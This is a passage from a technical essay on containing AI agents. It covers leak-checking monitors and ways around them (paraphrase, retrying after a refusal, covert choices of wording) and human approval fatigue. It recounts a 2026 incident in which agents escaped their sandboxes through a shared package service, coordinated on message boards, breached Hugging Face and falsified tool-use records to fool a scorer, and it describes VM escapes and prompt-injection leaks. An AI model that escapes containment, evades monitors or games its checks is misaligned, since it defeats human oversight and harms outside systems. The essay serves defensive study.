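| Asking it to tidy a list of true and invented facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Sending the request and receiving the data on separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The researchers also replaced the checker with fixed rules and repeated the shared-document attack. A rule that approved everything let 24.9% of the items leak. A rule that blocked everything going to unapproved recipients cut this to 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks, whereas it completed 72.4% with the checker. FlowSeal was also overcautious when sharing was legitimate. In a test where the owner would agree if asked, it passed on about a third of the requested items, while the four other defences passed on 61% to 86%.

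The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. A hostile agent would choose its wording to exploit this, and none of the tests measured deliberate evasion of this kind. An agent that FlowSeal blocks can also learn from the refusal, reword its text and try again. One function returns a redacted version of the text, which reveals what the checker detected.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent uses a second Claude model to judge potentially harmful actions before they run. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Withholding these prevents the agent from arguing for its actions and keeps instructions injected into tool results away from the reviewer. But without the results, the reviewer can't compare an outgoing message with the confidential file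 it may have come from. It has to judge by the destination, the visible command and what the user asked for, whereas FlowSeal's checker has the records it needs to make the comparison.

Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic tuned the reviewer for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. It lists a misaligned model among the four threats it considered, but says it does not currently see that threat in practice.

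Here too, an agent can try more than once. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 16% over three attempts and 69% over twenty. Real attempts would not be independent, because a reviewer may refuse every version of the same request, or a hostile agent may improve with each refusal.

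### How well people review

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers refused, while the model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

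| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the model and a person would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The model alone stopped 89.0%. Adding a person helped so little partly because people refused only 5.2% of the commands the model missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

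Anthropic published these results when it made the model reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a harmful release disguised as ordinary correspondence would be harder to notice.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a plan than about another command in a long series. This is another reason to ask for approval of a release before the planner has read the secret.

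Fewer prompts might also let people pay more attention to each one. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each of their agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the whole benchmark. Basic label checks reduced this to 32.4, FIDES to 18.8 and Prudentia to about 17. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 and FIDES 36.8. Kim and colleagues' Flowsh made similar reductions on the command line.

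These savings depend on an honest planner. If the policy never accepts the planner's own decision as a reason to release data, a basic agent with o3-mini would need between 32 and 48 approvals, by the same reasoning as for its completion rate. A person handling them all in one session would be approaching the point at which Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. Kolluri and colleagues warn about this fatigue, but their security result assumes that a person will stop any harmful action an injection causes.

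Prudentia can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, but not to declassify secret data. Its designers argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each tool call separately. This is also safer against a hostile planner, because once a user had declassified the merger file for one message to the bank, the planner could put its contents into every later message to anyone.

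They leave the design of the approval prompt to future work. A useful prompt would show the exact text, every recipient and the labels on the data. The software should fill in those details itself, because letting the planner write the prompt would give the planner another chance to mislead the reviewer.

### When the message looks harmless

Suppose the planner has read the merger file and wants to send Eve a note about lunch. A reviewer can see who will receive the note, whether it contains anything recognisable from the file, and whether the task called for a note. Reviewers can catch many leaks from such visible signs. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the reviewer stopped it because of the destination.

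The reviewer can't see why the planner proposed lunch on Thursday rather than Friday. The information lies in the choice between acceptable messages, as with a covert channel in ordinary text. Giving the reviewer the merger file helps with paraphrases, but it doesn't explain the choice of day, just as reading Alice's bid didn't help the auctioneer.

A more useful question is whether the message needs the secret at all. A lunch invitation doesn't, so a new session that has never had access to the merger file can write it from Alice's original request. That session can't reveal anything about the merger, whatever it writes. The planner that read the file must not write the request or choose when to start the session, since either could leak information from the file.

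An announcement of the merger does need the secret. Alice can then decide which facts to release and when, and a fresh session can write the announcement from them. This takes more of her time than clicking "approve", and the session may write a worse announcement because it has less information. But she can judge a short list of facts instead of searching a finished message for hidden ones.

### Programs, people and Trojan horses

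Military computer security had to deal with untrusted programs and people who handled secrets. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a formal model for the US Department of Defense with two main rules. A user or program may not read data above its own security level, or write data below it.

The second rule is meant to restrict the software a cleared officer runs, rather than the officer, who could repeat a secret over dinner anyway. That software might be a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly using the user's authority to do something else. A text editor, for example, might copy a secret report into a public file while the officer corrects the spelling. The rule against writing down blocks the copy, whatever the editor's code does.

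The officer, by contrast, may log in at the lower level and write an unclassified memo from memory. The computer does not check the memo against the secrets the officer knows, so the military relied on background checks, training and the threat of prison. The model also allowed for trusted subjects, which are exempt from the rule against writing to a lower level if someone has shown them to be trustworthy. A program that declassifies data needs this exemption.

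An AI agent belongs partly to both categories. Software can confine it like the text editor, by labelling everything it reads. But its users want it to exercise judgement like the officer, for example by deciding which parts of a confidential report can go into a public summary. An agent with that power is a trusted subject, and nobody has yet shown that a language model deserves the exemption. Developers test their models, but a hostile one could behave well during the tests, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it.

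In one respect, though, an agent is easier to contain than an officer. Unlike the officer, it doesn't remember the secret in its next session, as long as any saved notes keep their labels and the developer hasn't trained the model on the conversation.

### What transfers from insider security

Schuett (2026) wrote *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argued that traditional security controls are not enough for software that holds legitimate credentials and can improvise. He wants organisations to treat agents as possible insider threats, give them only the access their work requires, and monitor them continuously. Organisations have decades of experience applying such controls to people, but not all of it carries over to agents.

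The case of Ana Montes shows how much a trusted person can get past security controls. Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in 2001 and passed a polygraph during that time. She memorised what she read at work, typed it up at home and passed it on. The FBI found that she had not taken documents out of the office, on paper or electronically.

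Data-loss monitoring, which looks for sensitive files in email, uploads and removable drives, would have found nothing. Two-person control, which requires two people for certain actions, would not have helped much, because her job was to read reports alone. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996. This led only to an interview, but the security officer remembered it four years later when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent.

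Unlike a human insider, an AI agent can't go home and type up what it remembers. Everything it sends has to pass through software that the organisation controls, so a label check can cover paraphrased and remembered information, which an office search can't. But the agent's legitimate work gives it many more chances to communicate than Montes had. She had to arrange meetings and coded messages, while an assistant may write to outsiders all day.

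Two-person control works better against someone who has to copy files or change a system. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a system administrator's access, copied large numbers of classified documents from the US National Security Agency. After he leaked them in 2013, the agency announced a two-person rule for its administrators. A comparable rule for agents would require separate approval for bulk exports, changes to labels and new recipients. These actions are rare enough that a reviewer might still pay attention.

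Separation of duties goes further by dividing one transaction among several people. For example, the employee who orders goods should not also confirm their delivery and approve the payment. In their 1987 comparison of commercial and military security, David Clark and David Wilson called this a strong control as long as the employees don't collude. They suggested choosing the people at random, so that anyone planning a fraud could not count on being paired with an accomplice.

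An agent's designer can separate duties by having different components propose, approve and send each release, as in Zheng and Yang's system of signed grants. Pairing the planner with a random reviewer doesn't help if every reviewer is a copy of the planner's model, because any of them might collude with it. Claude Code's reviewer and planner both come from Anthropic, so they may share weaknesses even if they are different models. A reviewer from another developer reduces that risk, and ordinary code that applies a fixed rule shares no habits with the planner that the planner could exploit.

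Monitoring people also relies on signs that agents don't give. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies insider cases, found that many employees who stole trade secrets did so within about a month of resigning. An employer can watch departing staff more closely, but a model doesn't resign. It also has no normal working hours and may open thousands of files on an ordinary day, so unusual volume is a weaker signal than it is for a person. An agent's monitor can do better by comparing each action with the agent's task. If Alice asked for a budget summary, opening the merger file is suspicious even if the agent opens no other file that day.

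## Attacks on the enforcement layer itself

Label checks, leak budgets and approval prompts all run in software. If a hostile planner can alter that software or find a route it doesn't cover, even a perfect policy gives no protection. Operating system designers have long required three things of a reference monitor. It must check every action against the policy (complete mediation). It must be tamper resistant, so that the programs it controls cannot change it or the data it relies on. It and the rest of the trusted computing base must also be small enough for people to verify.

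### What the trusted computing base contains

An agent that uses labels needs a larger trusted computing base than a simple sandbox does. The table follows the list of trusted parts in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and adds what a hostile planner could do if it controlled each one.

| Part | Job | What a hostile planner could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Record who may read each piece of data | Mark the budget file as public |
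| Propagation code | Gives derived data the right label | Write a summary that carries no label |
| Policy | States which flows are allowed | Add Eve as a permitted recipient |
| Tool gateway and network proxy | Check calls and outgoing traffic | Send messages without a check |
| Operating system and sandbox | Keep the agent's code away from everything else | Alter any of the other parts |

The list should also include any part of a tool that the checks depend on. If the monitor gets a message's recipients from the email tool, a planner that can alter the tool can hide Eve's address.

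Complete mediation is hard because an agent can often produce the same effect in several ways. It might send a file by email, from the command line or through a web page, and a check on the email tool covers only the first. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers but exempted a common network-testing command, and a researcher's injected instructions got the agent to leak secret keys through that command. ChatGPT's saved memories were not tamper-resistant. An untrusted page could add text to them, which the app treated as the user's own preferences, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

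### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents got past both kinds of protection in the summer of 2026, according to the company's technical report of 26 August. Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages.

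| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team notices such activity at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
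| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes Artifactory, and staff rebuild it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories |
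| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board by 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

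Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. Commercial models did not process the attack data because their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines.

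The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer actually checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

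### The flow through Artifactory

OpenAI's network rules forbade a sandbox from sending data to the internet but allowed it to contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. Denning's model does not permit a policy that allows both steps but forbids their combination. The restriction therefore depended on Artifactory not passing anything on. Applying Lampson's transitivity rule would also have revealed the mistake, because Artifactory was not confined and nobody had shown that it could withstand a hostile user.

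Passing data between sandboxes was even simpler. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for installing packages, and those credentials also let them write files that other agents could read. The agents built the first message board without exploiting any flaw. To reach the internet, they had to exploit flaws in Artifactory, including some that its developer did not know about.

During the July rebuild, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the vulnerable functions it had found. But agents in separate sandboxes could still change the shared service, and within about two days they had found another part of it where they could leave text.

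If Artifactory had enforced labels, it could have stopped the messages. Anything an agent wrote would have carried its sandbox's label, and agents in other sandboxes could not have read it. But this would have put Artifactory, a large program with many functions, inside the trusted computing base. A simpler design gives each sandbox its own read-only copy of the approved packages. The copy has to be complete before the agent starts. If a shared service fetches packages on request, each request changes what the service stores, and other agents may be able to see the change.

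OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment. Its new rules bar high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored pages for specific tasks. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster enforce the network limits.

### Evidence about a hostile model

Some agents copied private Hugging Face data into public datasets, but they did so to share material with other agents or store it for later use. None set out to give OpenAI's secrets to an outsider. The incident is strong evidence that current models can defeat a real containment system, and that they may do so without aiming to escape. It provides no estimate of how often a model would try to leak protected information.

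A hostile model might also be harder to catch than these agents, which crashed the service they depended on and discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate applies to agents that write down their plans, which a model trying to avoid detection might not do.

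OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later tests with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is good evidence about a model that follows clear instructions, but it does not establish a limit on what a hostile model could do with the same access.

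Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records of their own tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small, obvious tests. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no attempt to deceive people this way. A leak budget or an audit that relies on such records can still be wrong, so a component that the agent cannot tamper with has to write them.

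The investigators also had to rely on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The same model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand and noticed no deliberate deception, but say they might have missed it.

### The dispute over sandboxing

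Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubted better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, published in September, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argues that if personal agents exchange such messages through email, Slack or shared documents, they have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next.

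An agent can send messages to another agent without breaking out of a sandbox, because email and shared documents are channels the user wants it to have. Integrity labels can mark another agent's message as untrusted, but if the receiving agent is already hostile, only the confidentiality checks limit what it can send.

A test by the security company Trail of Bits challenged the sandbox more directly. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The researcher counted three escapes:

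- The first used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's operating system. It crashed the host before the agent could read the target file, but the researcher was confident that a revised attempt would work.
- After an update, the agent used known flaws that the researcher's version of Linux had not yet fixed.
- After the researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the agent found several new flaws and combined them into a reliable escape.

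Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, passed on the result with the comment "It won't work". The test used one developer's machine, which ran an older version of Linux with protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent also worked on the virtual machine from the host, so it had information that a confined agent would lack. The result is therefore a weaker measure of how often a confined agent would escape, but the new flaws were in widely used software. The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine system with far fewer features to attack, though it crashed the host. Trail of Bits recommends such systems, along with fast updates, minimal access, active monitoring and a time limit for each agent.

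The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, drew a different lesson from the OpenAI incident. He thought an open-weight model from 2025 could have managed such an escape with suitable software around it, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to the argument that capable models will always break out. In the incident, OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but Artifactory made requests on their behalf that no check covered, so mediation was incomplete. Artifactory's shared storage also let information flow between sandboxes, and the agents had more access than they needed to install packages. The paper argues that the boundary was badly implemented, so the incident doesn't settle whether a good one would hold. It accepts that building a good one is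 difficult, particularly around large general-purpose services.

That reply explains the message board well, but it leaves out part of the incident. On 19 July, agents also used a known flaw in Linux to take control of the machine beneath their container, which was a failure of tamper resistance. Such failures are harder to prevent by careful design, because designers can list the services a sandbox may contact but not the undiscovered flaws in millions of lines of code. Numbers favour the attacker as well. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

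1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%,

and with a message board, one success is enough for all of them.

A second barrier can still help. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls refused the connection. The agent got out only by going through Artifactory. Without such a service, it would have had to defeat the network controls as well. The evidence supports using separate barriers with little code in each, rather than relying on an ordinary virtual machine alone.

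### What the seL4 proof covers

Developers of a small component can try to prove that it has no flaws instead of searching for them. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core that does as little as possible and leaves everything else to separate programs. seL4 divides a machine into partitions, and a policy sets which partitions may send information to which others.

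*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes the proof that seL4 enforces such a policy. The property is a relative of noninterference called nonleakage, and the researchers reduced it to a condition on single steps. Let p be a partition, r the partition now running, and sched the scheduler, which decides who runs next. Then for any two states s and t that the system can reach,

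s =ₚ t, s =_sched t, and (if r may send to p, then s =ᵣ t) together imply step(s) =ₚ step(t).

Suppose r holds the merger file and may not send to p. The condition then places no requirement on r's contents, so states s and t can hold different versions of the file. If s and t looked the same to p and to the scheduler before the step, they must still look the same to p afterwards. Applying this step by step covers runs of any length, whatever program r is running.

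An earlier proof had shown that seL4's C code behaves as its abstract description specifies, so the researchers could prove the property for the description and carry it over to the code. This took 27,756 lines of proof for 8,830 lines of C, and roughly 51 person-months. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all the proofs about seL4 now total about 200,000 lines.

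The result holds only if the scheduler gives each partition a fixed time slice in a fixed order, because otherwise a partition could signal to the others by keeping the processor busy for longer. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the proof rules out storage channels only through parts of the machine that the kernel knows about. The proof also does not model time.

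Timing channels therefore remain possible. A program that uses a lot of memory pushes other programs' data out of the processor's cache, which slows those programs down. An experimental version of seL4 tries to prevent this by giving partitions separate copies of the kernel and taking protective steps, such as clearing caches, when it switches between them. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on the existing proof to work towards one for this kind of protection.

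A verified kernel would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to take over the machines beneath them, but it would not have stopped the message board, because the policy let every sandbox exchange data with Artifactory and seL4 would have enforced that policy correctly. Preventing the flow between sandboxes would have required a different policy, or a proof that covered Artifactory as well as the kernel.

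### Proofs written with AI

Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work, but AI is changing that quickly. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had both failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4. By September, a team at MIT had used Claude Code to help verify all of xv6, a small operating system kernel written for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line.

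The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail and were heavily involved in designing its intermediate steps. Their prompts added up to about three times the length of the paper. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and a bug in the formal model of the processor. A valid proof that relied on that model could still have given false assurance about the real chip.

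Using an untrusted model to write a proof is safer than using one to review a message, because a small program can check every step of the proof. *SLED-IFV* (2026) applies this idea to noninterference in hardware designs. A language model generates ways to split a hard proof into easier parts, and a conventional verifier accepts or rejects the result. If the verifier works correctly, a bad split can waste time but can't make it accept a false claim.

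The statement of the theorem is easier to get wrong than its proof. A hostile model that helped write the definitions could leave out a channel, and the proof checker would accept a valid proof of a weaker claim. People therefore have to read the definitions and assumptions. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design that protects an agent's stored memory, the proof software gives only a warning if someone omits a proof, so a reader also has to check the printed list of assumptions. No machine checks that the formal model matches the system described in the paper.

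Complete mediation, meaning that the monitor sees every action, is often one of these assumptions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives machine-checked rules for what an agent may do, but the proof doesn't establish complete mediation in a real system. This assumption failed at OpenAI. Proving complete mediation would require describing every service the agent can reach, which is practical for a sandbox with three connections but not for one attached to a company's whole network.

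### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes different barriers for different products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, with an optional sandbox that lets it read files and change those in its workspace but blocks the network by default. Adding this sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords and keys for other services are kept outside the virtual machine.

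Anthropic designed Cowork's virtual machine partly in case Claude itself "behave[s] in a misaligned manner". Limits of this kind also work when nobody has reason to suspect the request. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking the connection to that server would have stopped the leak.

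The barriers have also failed. Cowork's network proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy checked the destination's address but not the account. In terms of FIDES's reader check, it treated Anthropic as the recipient, when the real recipient was the account's owner.

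Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only the credentials issued for that session. The new proxy sits inside the virtual machine, because from outside a legitimate request looks the same as a forged one. Its location makes it more exposed to a hostile model, which might be able to alter it after gaining full control of the virtual machine. Anthropic counts two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms as able to survive such a takeover.

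At start-up, Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could plant settings that ran commands before any check applied. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

In Anthropic's experience, established components such as virtual machine software have held up, and the parts it built itself have been the weakest. It reached that view about three months before Trail of Bits published its escapes, which involved different virtual machine software from Cowork's. Strong isolation also makes Cowork harder for companies to monitor, because their security tools can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live.

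Mistakes in setting up a barrier can matter more than its strength. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had attacked real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests had left the connection open, so Claude reached those systems without having to bypass a barrier.
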